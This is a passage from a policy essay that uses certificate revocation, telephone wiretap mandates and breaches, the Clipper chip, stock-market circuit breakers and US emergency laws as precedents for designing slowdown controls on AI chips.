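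*MRSP 3.0* discusses a tougher Mozilla draft that would have had authorities revoke a sample of 30 live certificates as a test. One authority objected that its contracts let it revoke for security or compliance reasons, but not for practice, and that it would have to renegotiate with every customer. The objection is reasonable, but the tests that are permitted barely involve customers, who are the part of the system most likely to fail. A tabletop exercise might have revealed that DigiCert's database team was hard to reach, but it could not have shown that customers would mistake the warning for a scam.

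DigiCert's own drills went beyond discussion. It trained more staff to search the database and set a target of six hours for producing a list of affected certificates. In 2025 it ran an unannounced test, which the team passed without help from the compliance experts, and it planned to repeat the exercise every month with harder cases. These measures address the 20 hours DigiCert spent compiling its list in July 2024, but not the nearly five days that followed.

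### Certificates that expire sooner

The other reform makes revocation less necessary by shortening the life of certificates. In April 2025 the forum voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a website certificate in steps from March 2026 to March 2029 (CA/Browser Forum, 2025). According to Encryption Consulting, 25 authorities voted in favour and none against, and all four big browser makers agreed. Let's Encrypt also offers certificates that last about six days. The forum's rules do not require authorities to revoke such short-lived certificates, because they soon expire anyway.

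If an authority stops renewing a certificate, the certificate expires, and a browser can detect this without consulting a revocation list or a server. Shorter lifetimes require websites to contact the authority more often. The last column below assumes that a site renews when a third of the lifetime remains, a common setting for automated software.

| Maximum lifetime | Applies | Longest a certificate survives without renewal | Outage a site can sit out |
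|---|---|---|---|
| 398 days | Until March 2026 | 398 days | About 133 days |
| 200 days | From March 2026 | 200 days | About 67 days |
| 100 days | From March 2027 | 100 days | About 33 days |
| 47 days | From March 2029 | 47 days | About 16 days |
| 6 days | Optional | 6 days | About 2 days |

Even a 47-day certificate lifetime is far too long for an emergency like DigiNotar's, so authorities will still need revocation for years. A six-day lifetime might be short enough for many purposes, but a website would then become inaccessible if an outage at its authority prevented renewal over a weekend. Expiring licences on AI chips involve the same trade-off.

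Frequent renewal also forces customers to automate, which DigiCert called the underlying cure for its delays. But automation brings new faults. Encryption Consulting warns of sites that obtain a new certificate but never install it, so the renewal log looks fine and the problem goes unnoticed until the old certificate expires.

Short lifetimes would also change what a customer like Alegeus could ask a court to do. A restraining order stopped DigiCert from revoking Alegeus's certificates for a few days. If certificates lasted only six days, a judge would have to order an authority to issue new ones, and American courts are usually more reluctant to compel an action than to forbid one. An authority could then cut off a customer by not renewing its certificate, and the customer would have less than a week to get that decision overruled.

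## Wiretapping functions built into telephone networks

Telephone companies install wiretapping functions in their exchanges so that police with a court order can listen to a suspect's calls. The weakness of these functions is that they work for anyone who gains control of them. Large American carriers use them routinely, so there they are not strictly standby controls. But the same software can sit unused in the equipment of a company that has no plans for it, as it did in Greece before intruders used it to tap the prime minister's phone. A slowdown feature in an AI chip would also sit unused for most of its life.

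### What the 1994 Act required

Police could once tap a call by finding the copper wires that ran to the caller's house. Digital technology made this harder, and in October 1994 Congress passed the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA). The act requires carriers to ensure that their equipment can isolate one customer's communications and let the government intercept them without picking up anyone else's. The equipment must also supply call-identifying information, such as the numbers a customer dials. It must deliver all this to the government unobtrusively and protect the privacy of everyone the interception order does not cover.

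CALEA provides the capability to wiretap, but the authority to order a wiretap comes from older statutes, passed in 1968 and 1978. As a safeguard, Section 105 of CALEA allows a tap inside a carrier's switching premises to start only with lawful authorisation and only if one of the carrier's employees acts to start it. Police therefore cannot switch on a tap from their own office. Some designers of AI chip controls similarly want several parties to approve any enforcement action.

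Congress also limited the Act in other ways. Under the U.S. Code's *Assistance capability requirements*, law-enforcement officials may not require a particular design or forbid a company from adopting a product. A carrier does not have to decrypt a message unless it supplied the encryption and holds the key. The Act also exempts private networks and "information services", which store, process or retrieve information over telecommunications.

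The House report on the bill stated that email providers, online services and internet service providers were "not subject to CALEA". But it also said, in a passage quoted in the FCC's *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2005), that storing an email was exempt and transmitting one was not. People could therefore disagree in good faith about what Congress had promised the internet industry.

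### Extending the Act to the internet

In March 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecoms, to apply CALEA to broadband and internet phone calls. They argued that providers without interception functions were already compromising important surveillance. The FCC agreed in August 2005 and gave providers until May 2007 to comply.

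It relied on a clause that it had never used before, the Substantial Replacement Provision. This clause allows the FCC to treat a company as a telecommunications carrier if three conditions hold:

- The company switches or transmits communications.
- Its service replaces "a substantial portion of the local telephone exchange service".
- Treating it as a carrier is in the public interest.

Some companies argued that a service met the second condition only once it was widely used. The FCC instead asked whether the service replaced a significant part of what an individual customer had used a telephone line for. In 1994 people commonly dialled in to the internet over that line, and broadband had since replaced this use.

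In 1994, a tap on a household's telephone line could pick up its internet traffic along with its calls. If the household later switched to cable, the tap lost that traffic, even though the court's power to order surveillance had not changed. This is the best argument that the extension only kept pace with technology. FCC Chairman Martin (2005) made a similar case in *Statement of Chairman Kevin J. Martin*, noting that the new services were growing exponentially.

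The American Council on Education, which represents universities, and several other groups challenged the decision. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected their petition by two votes to one in June 2006 (*American Council on Education v. Federal Communications Commission*). Their best argument was that the FCC had already classified broadband as purely an information service under a different statute, which defined the term in almost the same words as CALEA. The majority replied that CALEA exempts companies only "insofar as" they provide information services, so one broadband service could be partly covered and partly exempt. Email storage and web hosting remained exempt. The universities also feared that the FCC would extend the rules throughout their campus networks, but the court found this concern premature because private networks were still excluded.

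Judge Harry Edwards, who dissented, called the FCC's reasoning "utter gobbledygook". Information services by definition operate "via telecommunications", so if the FCC could always separate out the telecommunications part, the exemption would cover nothing. Edwards thought the FCC could apply the Act to internet calls, which serve the same purpose as telephone calls, but needed a new law to cover broadband. Senator Patrick Leahy, the Act's primary sponsor, also thought the decision went against what Congress had intended, according to CBS News' *White House Wins Wiretap Appeal*.

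Edwards probably had the better reading of the text, but the majority only had to find the responsible agency's interpretation reasonable, under a doctrine that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. A regulator who tried to stretch an old statute to cover AI chips would now get less deference from judges.

The extension required more companies to install the functions, but police still used them for court-ordered surveillance, so it was not mission creep in the strict sense. An internet provider that had relied on the 1994 assurance nevertheless had some reason to feel misled. If an AI law exempted some companies today, they might reasonably expect to lose that exemption once the technology changed.

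### The Greek wiretaps of 2004–2005

Vodafone Greece ran its mobile network on exchanges from the Swedish manufacturer Ericsson. The exchanges included Ericsson's interception software, but Vodafone had not bought the separate system that manages and logs taps. In "The Athens Affair", published in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, Prevelakis and Spinellis describe how intruders used the software to tap the phones of about a hundred people, including the prime minister.

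The taps came to light by accident when Ericsson, investigating why some text messages were not arriving, found unauthorised software in the exchanges. Vodafone had the software removed quickly, which stopped the eavesdropping but also warned the eavesdroppers before investigators could trace them. Two years later, nobody had publicly identified them.

A management system would have let Vodafone compare the taps that had been properly ordered with the taps running in its exchanges. Any tap running without a proper order would have needed an explanation. Without the system, Vodafone could intercept calls but had no routine way of noticing that anyone was doing so. A log would not have been a complete defence, since a skilled intruder may be able to alter it, but this is harder when the log is kept on a separate system.

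Spinellis confirms in *A Phone Exchange Rootkit* that the intruders exploited the lawful-interception function and that logging and orderly procedure were severely lacking. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin drew two lessons in *The Greek Cellphone Tapping Scandal* (2007). One was about logs, including those engineers keep for reasons other than security. The other was that wiretapping functions built into a network are attractive targets for abuse. The cryptographer Matt Blaze also reached this second conclusion.

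Both lessons are sound, but the second applies especially to a function that its owner does not use. Vodafone gained nothing from having the interception software without the system to run it, so it would have lost very little by leaving the software out. A chip maker could easily repeat the mistake. It might put a slowdown feature into every chip because one design is cheaper than two, but supply the approval system and the logs only to customers whom a regulator had told to use them. All other customers would have a working slowdown feature and no way to see who had used it.

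### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials say is backed by the Chinese state, broke into telephone and internet companies in the United States and elsewhere. The breaches became public in autumn 2024. Nextgov's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say* (2024) reports that by that December officials had counted about 80 victims worldwide, including AT&T and Verizon.

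Press reports quickly linked the breaches to the wiretapping systems that CALEA requires, but some of the commentary went further than the confirmed facts. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, said the hackers had stolen customers' call records and compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied some information subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests. The FBI (2025) repeated this the following April. In these statements, neither agency claimed that the hackers had used the interception functions to start their own taps, as the intruders in Greece had done.

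A senior FBI official told reporters in December 2024 that the hackers had accessed the CALEA systems but had not always entered through them. At two of the companies, they had explored other parts of the network first. Removing the wiretapping systems would therefore not have kept the hackers out of at least those two networks, and they could still have stolen the call records. But removing them would have denied the hackers the material about court orders, which is especially valuable to a foreign intelligence service because it can reveal which of its agents the FBI is watching. A licence server for AI chips would hold a comparable list of how many chips each company was running and where.

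The government's own systems were vulnerable too. On 17 February 2026 the FBI began investigating abnormal activity in an unclassified system that stores data on whom surveillance targets call and who calls them. Nextgov's *Suspected Chinese breach of FBI system exposed surveillance targets’ phone numbers* (2026) reported a suspected link to China, citing people familiar with the matter. The FBI classed the breach as a "major incident", according to Bloomberg's *FBI Calls Breach of Sensitive Agency Networks a ‘Major Incident’* (2026). Good security at the carriers would not have protected this data, because it had already left their systems.

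### Who must secure the wiretaps

The FCC first responded to Salt Typhoon on 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration. It ruled that section 105 of CALEA required carriers to secure their networks against all unlawful interception, not just to control taps by police. It suggested that a carrier would probably fail to meet this duty without basic measures such as changing default passwords, fixing known flaws and requiring a second proof of identity at login. It also proposed rules that would require a wide range of communications companies to write and follow security plans.

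Three industry associations asked the FCC to reconsider, and in November 2025, under new leadership, it withdrew both the ruling and the proposal. In *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), the FCC argued that Section 105 covers only interception within a carrier's "switching premises", while the ruling had applied to the carrier's entire network. It said the section also concerns communications in transit, while measures such as better passwords protect stored data as well. The FCC added that it could enforce CALEA only through formal rules, and that its predecessors had acted without asking for public comment.

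These legal arguments are respectable, and the complaint about public comment is fair. The policy argument is weaker. The FCC relied on the carriers' account of their voluntary improvements, including faster repairs and better monitoring, although it wrote in its own order that the hackers had exploited publicly known flaws and other avoidable weaknesses. The carriers were asking the FCC to trust them to fix the remaining flaws after they had left known ones open. Gomez (2025) argued in *Statement of Commissioner Anna M. Gomez* that the attack had shown how few incentives companies had to address such vulnerabilities.

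In 2005, the FCC read the Act's exemptions narrowly so that more companies would have to make their networks tappable. A later FCC read carriers' duty to secure those networks narrowly. Each reading may be defensible, but together they left the duty to provide access much broader than the duty to protect it. Legislators could avoid this in an AI law by putting both duties in the same clause, with the same scope.

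Congress had not filled the gap by late 2026. In September, Senators Mark Warner and Ted Cruz introduced a bill that would give government and industry 18 months after its passage to write voluntary security practices (Starks (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate leaders introduce bill to bolster telecom cybersecurity*). Independent assessors could certify companies that chose to take part. Cruz argued, correctly, that rigid federal rules quickly go out of date. But even if the bill had passed immediately, the practices would not have been due until more than three years after the breaches became public.

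In November 2026 it emerged that a June 2022 report commissioned by CISA had warned officials of "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telecoms networks (Gallagher, 2026, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*). CISA kept the report from the public for four years. Senator Ron Wyden believes that publishing it in 2022 would have given Congress time to set mandatory standards and prevent the Salt Typhoon hacks. That is uncertain, partly because Congress has still not set any. Former officials also told Gallagher that the hackers had used one weakness from the report, in an old signalling protocol, for early reconnaissance but not to get in. Still, keeping the report secret removed one of the few pressures on carriers to improve their security.

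### The Clipper chip

The software in the Greek exchanges was obscure to the people whose calls it could intercept, but the public knew about the government access function in the Clipper chip, which Nvidia cites in its case against kill switches. The Clinton administration announced the chip in April 1993 as a voluntary standard for encrypted telephones. The National Security Agency (NSA) had designed it to scramble calls with a secret cipher. Two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and police with legal authority could obtain both halves and decrypt the calls.

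Splitting the key between two agencies was a serious attempt to prevent abuse, since neither could decrypt anything alone. But buyers still had to trust two parts of the same government, and outside researchers could not examine the cipher. Foreign customers had even less reason to buy a telephone whose calls American officials could decrypt, and other encryption was available without these drawbacks.

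Then in 1994 Blaze, who worked at AT&T, found that users could keep the encryption and defeat the government's access. Each call carried a data field that police needed to identify the chip and recover the call's key. The receiving chip checked the field with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could generate random fields until one passed, which Blaze estimated would take about 42 minutes on average with the hardware available. The receiving chip would then accept the call, but police couldn't use the field to recover the key.

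The Clipper chip sold poorly outside the government, and officials gave up on it within a few years. Honest buyers disliked it, and it was unreliable against the criminals who most wanted to evade it. This weakens the case that openness alone would make a slowdown feature acceptable. Disclosing the feature would address complaints about secrecy, but customers will also ask who holds the keys and whether they can buy something else. AI companies have fewer alternatives to Nvidia's chips than telephone buyers had to Clipper, so they might accept a feature they disliked, but having few alternatives would also give them a strong motive to look for ways around it.

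### The case for keeping the functions

Police and prosecutors reply that officers use wiretapping functions every day under warrants, and that the recordings provide evidence in serious cases that would be hard to get another way. They argue that the abuses justify logs and better security, and that removing the functions would make crime victims suffer for the carriers' carelessness.

Much of the evidence supports them. Logging was poor at Vodafone Greece, and Nextgov reported that many of the systems Salt Typhoon breached also lacked proper logging. Both failures had known remedies. Routine use also helps keep a function working, because an investigator who receives no data from a tap will report the problem the same day.

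Logs help to detect an intrusion but do not undo it. An FBI official said in 2026 that the Salt Typhoon hackers would probably keep the stolen data "in perpetuity" (Nextgov, *Chinese telecom hackers likely holding stolen data 'in perpetuity' for later attempts*, 2026). On a press call in December 2024, a CISA official advised the public to use encrypted messages and calls. If only the two people talking hold the keys, neither spies nor police can read what they intercept in the network. An FBI official on the same call preferred "responsibly managed" encryption, which to the FBI means encryption that still lets companies answer court orders, as The Intercept (2024) reported. Security experts have long doubted that anyone can build such access without also helping hackers.

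The argument from daily usefulness does not apply to a dormant function. A slowdown feature would provide no evidence for criminal investigations while dormant, so its expected benefit in an emergency would have to outweigh the risk of attack over those years. Its misuse can be easier to notice than that of a wiretap, which can copy calls for months without disturbing anyone. A company would notice within minutes if its chips suddenly ran at 1% of their normal speed. But it might mistake a 3% slowdown for an ordinary fault, so the feature would still need a log that the chip's owner could read.

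## Stock-market trading halts from 1987 to the present

Stock exchanges publish in advance exactly when they will stop trading, whereas wiretapping functions work best when nobody notices them. A market-wide circuit breaker temporarily halts all share trading when prices fall far enough in one day. American exchanges adopted theirs in 1988 and had activated it on five days by the end of 2020. It is the nearest precedent for a rule that slows AI, because it restrains many competing companies at once through systems those companies own and run for profit.

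### How a halt works

The American rule compares the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, with the previous day's close. The official investor guide *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* gives the trigger levels as falls of 7%, 13% and 20%. At declines this large, the market may run out of people willing to trade, according to NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024).

The S&P 500 closed at 2,972.37 on Friday 6 March 2020. A fall of 7 per cent, or 208.07 points, to 2,764.30 would therefore halt trading on Monday 9 March.

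| Fall in the index | Level on 9 March 2020 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2,764.30 | Trading stops for 15 minutes, if it is before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | 2,585.96 | Trading stops for another 15 minutes, if it is before 3:25 p.m. |
| 20% | 2,377.90 | Trading stops for the rest of the day, whatever the time |

The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day.

The halts start automatically, without a decision by any official. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study the exchanges carried out at the request of their regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the steps. S&P Dow Jones Indices, which maintains the index, recalculates it every second. A data processor shared by the exchanges checks each value against the three levels and sends a message when the index crosses one. The exchange that lists each share then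 halts it. After 15 minutes, that exchange holds an auction to find a new price, and other exchanges wait for the auction before trading the share again.

On 9 March the index crossed the 7% level at 9:34:13 a.m., and the auctions began at 9:49:13. Prices recovered a little, fell again to 8% below Friday's close, and ended the day 7.6% down.

In March 2020, CME, the Chicago company that runs the main market in S&P 500 futures (contracts to buy or sell the index at a later date), still halted trading manually. It did not receive the automatic messages, so its staff waited for the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) to announce each halt on a conference call and stopped trading about a minute late. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in those gaps. CME let the trades stand, but options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the halts began. The SEC (2022) later approved a rule change,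 and the filing for it described how options markets had worked to remove such delays.

### Triggers that went out of date

The rule dates from the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6% in a day. A presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady observed that the markets had in effect halted because their systems were overloaded. It preferred planned halts to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

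Under the 1988 rules, trading stopped for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400, which were then drops of 12% and 19%. As the Dow rose, the same point drops became smaller in percentage terms, and a 250-point drop was less than 4% by January 1997. The exchanges raised the triggers to 350 and 550 points, or 5.4% and 8.5%, but by that October a 350-point drop was only 4.5%.

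Market-wide circuit breakers first halted trading on 27 October 1997, and IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers* notes that this was the only day they did so before 2020. Trading stopped at 2:36 p.m. and resumed at 3:06. Over the next 24 minutes the Dow fell another 200 points and set off a second halt, which closed the market for the day because it came so late in the afternoon.

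SEC staff concluded that the triggers were far too low. The market had fallen by as much on 11 earlier days since 1945, and there was little sign that buyers had disappeared. The MWCB Working Group adds that the halt itself may have encouraged selling, because the second trigger was close to the first and everybody knew that reaching it would end the day's trading.

This decay was unusual because the equipment worked perfectly while the number of points that triggered a halt went out of date. In April 1998 the exchanges switched to triggers of 10%, 20% and 30%, which they converted into points every quarter. An AI rule triggered by a fixed number of operations could likewise go out of date as developers learn to train better models with less computing.

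### The flash crash and limits on single shares

The new triggers turned out to be too high. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and rebounded within minutes. About one security in seven fell more sharply than the broader market, and some traded for a single cent. The market-wide halt was not triggered because the fall did not reach 10%. A 10% fall would not have stopped trading either, because that halt did not apply after 2:30 p.m. CME's own system did pause its main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds, at about the time the fall ended.

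The exchanges then adopted the current levels of 7%, 13% and 20%, switched the benchmark from the Dow to the broader S&P 500, and began recalculating the triggers every day. They also allowed the 7% and 13% halts to be triggered until 3:25 p.m.

Regulators dealt with the one-cent trades separately by approving price limits for individual shares. The current system, Limit Up-Limit Down, sets a band around each share's recent average price. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes. For a large company's shares, the band was 5% either way for most of the day and 10% near the opening and the close, according to NYSE (2015).

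On 24 August 2015 these limits caused about 1,300 halts, although the S&P 500 never fell as much as 6% that day. Many of the halts affected exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Dealers normally keep a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds by trading both, but they could not do this reliably when some of those shares were halted or had not yet opened. Each halt followed the rules, but together the halts made prices less reliable. A slowdown feature that acted on each chip separately could cause similar trouble, because a training run spread over thousands of chips may stall when a few of them stop.

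### China's four days

China's rule for market-wide trading halts took effect on 1 January 2016. A 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On Monday 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the index hit both triggers. It hit both again on Thursday, and the market closed within half an hour of opening. Regulators suspended the rule that evening.

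*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustment, and contributed to volatility and speculation. China's rule repeated the American mistakes of 1997. Its first trigger was low, and a further fall of only two percentage points ended the day's trading. After the first halt, anyone who needed to sell knew that another small fall would prevent them from selling until the next morning. Under the current American rules, the second trigger, at 13%, is six percentage points beyond the first and stops trading for only 15 minutes.

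### Four halts in March 2020

The American rule had gone more than 22 years without an activation when the pandemic reached the markets. It then stopped trading four times in eight trading days:

| Date | Time of the 7% halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
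| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Trading in all of the more than 9,000 shares and funds stopped on time. Every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt, and quoted prices soon stopped swinging rapidly. The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts had worked as intended and appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm.

The group had an interest in that conclusion. Its members represented the exchanges and the industry's self-regulator, and its advisers came from large firms such as BlackRock and Citadel Securities. The group compared the halt days with ordinary days and with other turbulent days, but that comparison cannot show how prices would have moved without a halt.

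*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* used a method better suited to separating the effect of the halts from that of other events. Immediately after trading resumed, prices swung more and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume also rose, and buyers returned to the shares that had fallen furthest, so the study concluded that the halts were helpful overall. The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade body, reached a similar conclusion in a study of the same four halts. According to MIT Sloan, the finance professor Hui Chen was less sure and asked whether it was necessary to pause the market so often during "a major fundamental shock". A halt gives people time to notice a pricing mistake, but in March 2020 much of the fall reflected real bad news.

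Practice made the halts more acceptable. After 9 March, several members of an industry task force doubted that it made sense to stop trading minutes after the opening. Their views shifted over the next three halts, and the task force recommended no change. Shares reopened fastest after the fourth halt, which the working group attributes partly to experience and partly to the more gradual fall that day.

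### Testing the halts

Exchanges tested the system without waiting for a real crash. The shared data processors ran tests four times a year, and each exchange had to join at least two. Brokers and trading firms mostly took part by choice, although NYSE had required some of its members to join one test a year since 2018. Nevertheless, an industry figure named Bailey told Markets Media in March 2020 that years of calm had made the industry complacent about testing the limits of its systems.

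The most revealing test concerned the 20% halt, which had never happened. While preparing a rehearsal in 2019, the exchanges discovered that they had different plans for reopening the next morning, and that one data processor would have rejected or held back the day's closing prices. They resolved the difference in plans by agreeing to open as they would on any other day. They tested this successfully in September 2020, then decided that the reopening needed no special test in 2021 because they would be using the same procedure every trading morning. Few standby controls can rely on a daily routine in this way, but where possible it keeps them usable at little expense.

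The working group wanted every exchange to require its designated firms to join at least one test a year. Each firm would have to attest that it could do four things, or had tried to:

- receive and process the halt messages
- receive and process the messages that restart trading
- handle the related market data
- send orders after the halt in its usual way

This test is more complete than those certificate authorities now run because it includes the customers, but it cannot reproduce the fear of a real crash.

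The group also found that although S&P Dow Jones calculated the index separately in New Jersey, Chicago and London, one company ran all three centres. This shared dependence could make the backups fail together, and the group called it a single point of failure. It asked for an independent organisation to calculate the index as well, which S&P Dow Jones said it intended to arrange.

### The magnet effect

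Traders who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it starts, which pushes the price towards the trigger. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) compares how a mathematical model of a market behaves with and without a halt.

The mechanism depends on investors who have borrowed money. Suppose an investor has $100, borrows $300 and buys $400 of shares. While the market is open, the investor can sell a few shares at a time as prices fall. If the market stops and reopens 25% lower, the whole $100 is gone before the investor can act, so it is sensible to sell before the halt. The buyers will tend to be more pessimistic and pay less, so the price falls faster as the trigger approaches.

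In the model, as the market nears the trigger price, price swings grow sharply, sudden falls become more likely and trading surges. In an earlier version, by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), simply having a halt rule makes the market more likely to reach the trigger price. Halts in the model hurt investors who trade to spread their risks, but they can help when people are mostly speculating on mistaken beliefs.

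There is some evidence for the magnet effect. Chen and colleagues report that market data fit their predictions. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined shares that hit their individual price ceilings during a market collapse. On one measure, the pull of those ceilings grew sixfold as the index came within 3% of a market-wide halt. However, this result comes from a small group of shares and concerns ceilings, whereas the usual worry is about selling.

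The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group found no magnet effect, in which prices move faster toward a halt trigger as they near it, at either 7% or 13% in March 2020. On 11 March the S&P 500 fell 6.07% but rebounded before reaching the 7% trigger. On the days when trading was halted, the index kept falling after trading resumed, but it settled at different levels, all short of 13%. In 2016, an SEC advisory subcommittee had cited China when it proposed raising the first trigger from 7% back to 10%. The one person who sat on both bodies changed their mind after seeing the 2020 data.

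This evidence is limited because three of the four halts came within six minutes of the opening, one of them after a single second, which left hardly any time for a rush during normal trading. Only 18 March, when prices slid for about two hours before the halt, and perhaps 11 March provide much evidence about the 7% trigger. The group drew no conclusion about the 20% trigger because it lacked data. The effect is probably strongest where a halt is long and its trigger is close, as in China, and weak where traders expect trading to resume in 15 minutes.

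*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* instead proposes halting trading when prices become too volatile, rather than when they reach a set level. In its model, this reduces the magnet effect. But ordinary investors would find such a trigger harder to follow than a published index level.

### South Korea in 2026

South Korea's main stock market had 62 "sidecars" in 2026 by 25 November, compared with 60 in the previous 24 years, according to the financial news outlet 이데일리's *하루 만에 4700선 밀린 코스피…올해 사이드카, 24년치 넘었다* (2026). A sidecar is milder than a full trading halt and suspends only program trading (automated orders for many shares at once) for five minutes. On the main market, it takes effect when a futures index moves by at least 5% and the move lasts for a minute.

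Im (2026) points out in *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?* that the rules date from 2001, when algorithms did much less of the trading. Critics quoted by Lee (2026) in *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high* describe a magnet effect, in which investors rush to place orders before the suspension. They also think orders pile up during the five-minute suspension and then flood in. The United States scrapped its own sidecar in 1999. According to 박 (2026) in *"올해만 68번 울렸다"···30년 된 '사이드카' 무용론 확산*, the Korea Exchange has so far rejected calls to abolish the sidecar, arguing that it is meant to stop shocks in the futures market from spreading to shares. That is a narrower task than preventing a crash, so a continued fall does not prove that the sidecar failed.

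On 28 July 2026, South Korea's stock exchange triggered a sidecar and then a full circuit breaker. Under its rules, falls of 8% and 15% each stop trading for 20 minutes, followed by a 10-minute auction, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day (Xinhua, *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs*, 2026). On 6 November the exchange used a circuit breaker for the tenth time that year (The Korea Times, *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off*, 2026). Investors feared that the US midterm election results would slow the building of AI data centres. An order to slow AI could therefore also trigger trading halts.

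### Why traders accept the halts

Trading halts have stayed legitimate in large part because their triggers are published. Anyone can calculate the next day's trigger levels, so nobody could suspect an official of timing a halt to help a friend. On 9 March 2020, Fortune (2020) printed the two remaining levels, which were falls of 385 and 594 points.

Automatic halts also prevent arguments about exceptions. DigiCert lost days in 2024 to customers who each had a reason for needing more time, but a stock exchange takes no such requests. Because the rule stops everyone, a firm that obeys it does not lose business to a rival that keeps trading. The late halt in Chicago breached this principle, but it mattered little because the breach lasted only a minute.

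Traders cannot appeal a halt, but its short duration makes up for this. No court could review a 15-minute halt before it ended, but a trader who thinks it was a mistake has usually lost little by waiting. The exchanges and the SEC can study the event afterwards and change the levels that trigger a halt, as they did after 1997 and 2010. The exchanges write these rules, subject to the SEC's approval, which probably also helps make up for the lack of an appeal.

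China's rule was also published, automatic and the same for everyone, and it lasted four trading days. Those qualities protect a control from suspicions of favouritism, but they don't make up for badly chosen triggers. Triggers would be harder to choose for AI, which has no equivalent of the S&P 500 that all sides already trust. A useful pause in AI development would also probably last weeks or months, whereas fifteen minutes is long enough for traders to read the news. The longer pause would give companies a much stronger reason to object and to rush their computing through beforehand.

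## Two emergency laws: US economic powers and EU temporary protection

Most emergency laws let politicians judge whether there is an emergency, unlike stock exchange rules that halt trading when an index reaches a published number. American presidents have constantly used one such law, which gives them emergency economic powers, since 1979. In 2025, President Trump used it to tax imports from almost every country. The European Union, by contrast, adopted a law on temporary protection for refugees in 2001 but first activated it in 2022, eight days after Russia invaded Ukraine.

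### The two American Acts

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 because past emergencies tended to continue indefinitely. A Senate committee formed in 1973 had found four still in force, according to Becky Little's history of the Act for History.com. The oldest was the banking emergency Franklin Roosevelt declared in 1933. The Act ended all four and required presidents to declare any new emergency formally. An emergency now lapses after a year unless the president renews it.

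Declaring a national emergency gives the president access to powers in many other statutes. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute at New York University, counted 136 such powers in 2019. Presidents have relied most on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). Under its seemingly strict conditions, which the US Supreme Court summarised in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from outside the country. The president may then investigate, block, regulate or prohibit dealings in any property in which a foreign country or foreign citizen has an interest.

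In practice, the Act became the legal basis for most American sanctions. Bill Clinton used it to block diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone and to ban transactions with people who threatened the Middle East peace process. Treasury officials enforce sanctions under the Act every working day, so their ability to do so has had little chance to decay.

### Yearly renewal and the lost veto

The 1976 National Emergencies Act gave Congress its own check by letting the two chambers end an emergency with a concurrent resolution, which needs only simple majorities and never goes to the president. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, a deportation case, that Congress cannot overrule the executive by this kind of vote. To change anyone's legal rights, Congress must pass a measure through both chambers and send it to the president, who may veto it. Congress amended the Act to comply in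 1985.

The amendment made it much harder for Congress to end an emergency. With every member voting, 218 representatives and 51 senators could have ended one under the original procedure. If the president objects, it now takes 290 representatives and 67 senators. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared at the Mexican border to pay for a wall, with 59 senators in favour. Trump vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him, so the emergency continued. The same votes would have ended it under the 1976 rules.

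That left yearly renewal as the main limit, and it is weak because the president who wants to keep the powers also decides whether to renew them. Renewal takes only a short notice and needs no approval from a court or committee. In September 2024 Joe Biden continued the emergency that George W. Bush had declared three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The reason given in the notice, reprinted in CounselStack's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*, was that "the terrorist threat continues".

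According to the website PolicyRisk, which credits the Brennan Center's inventory, 43 emergencies were in force in early 2026. The page mislabels one of Trump's 2025 orders, so I would not rely on the exact figure, but the Supreme Court also refers to "dozens" under IEEPA alone. The oldest dates from November 1979, when Iranian students were holding American diplomats hostage in Tehran. It was still in force when the Court mentioned it 46 years later, although the hostages had come home in January 1981.

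These renewals have a respectable defence, since many of the old emergencies support sanctions that Congress is happy with and that would lose their legal basis if a renewal lapsed. But nobody can tell from a deadline that officials extend 46 times whether the original danger is still there. Casey and Rennack (2024), in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act*, noted that changes in how presidents used the Act had already led some people to question whether its oversight rules were robust enough.

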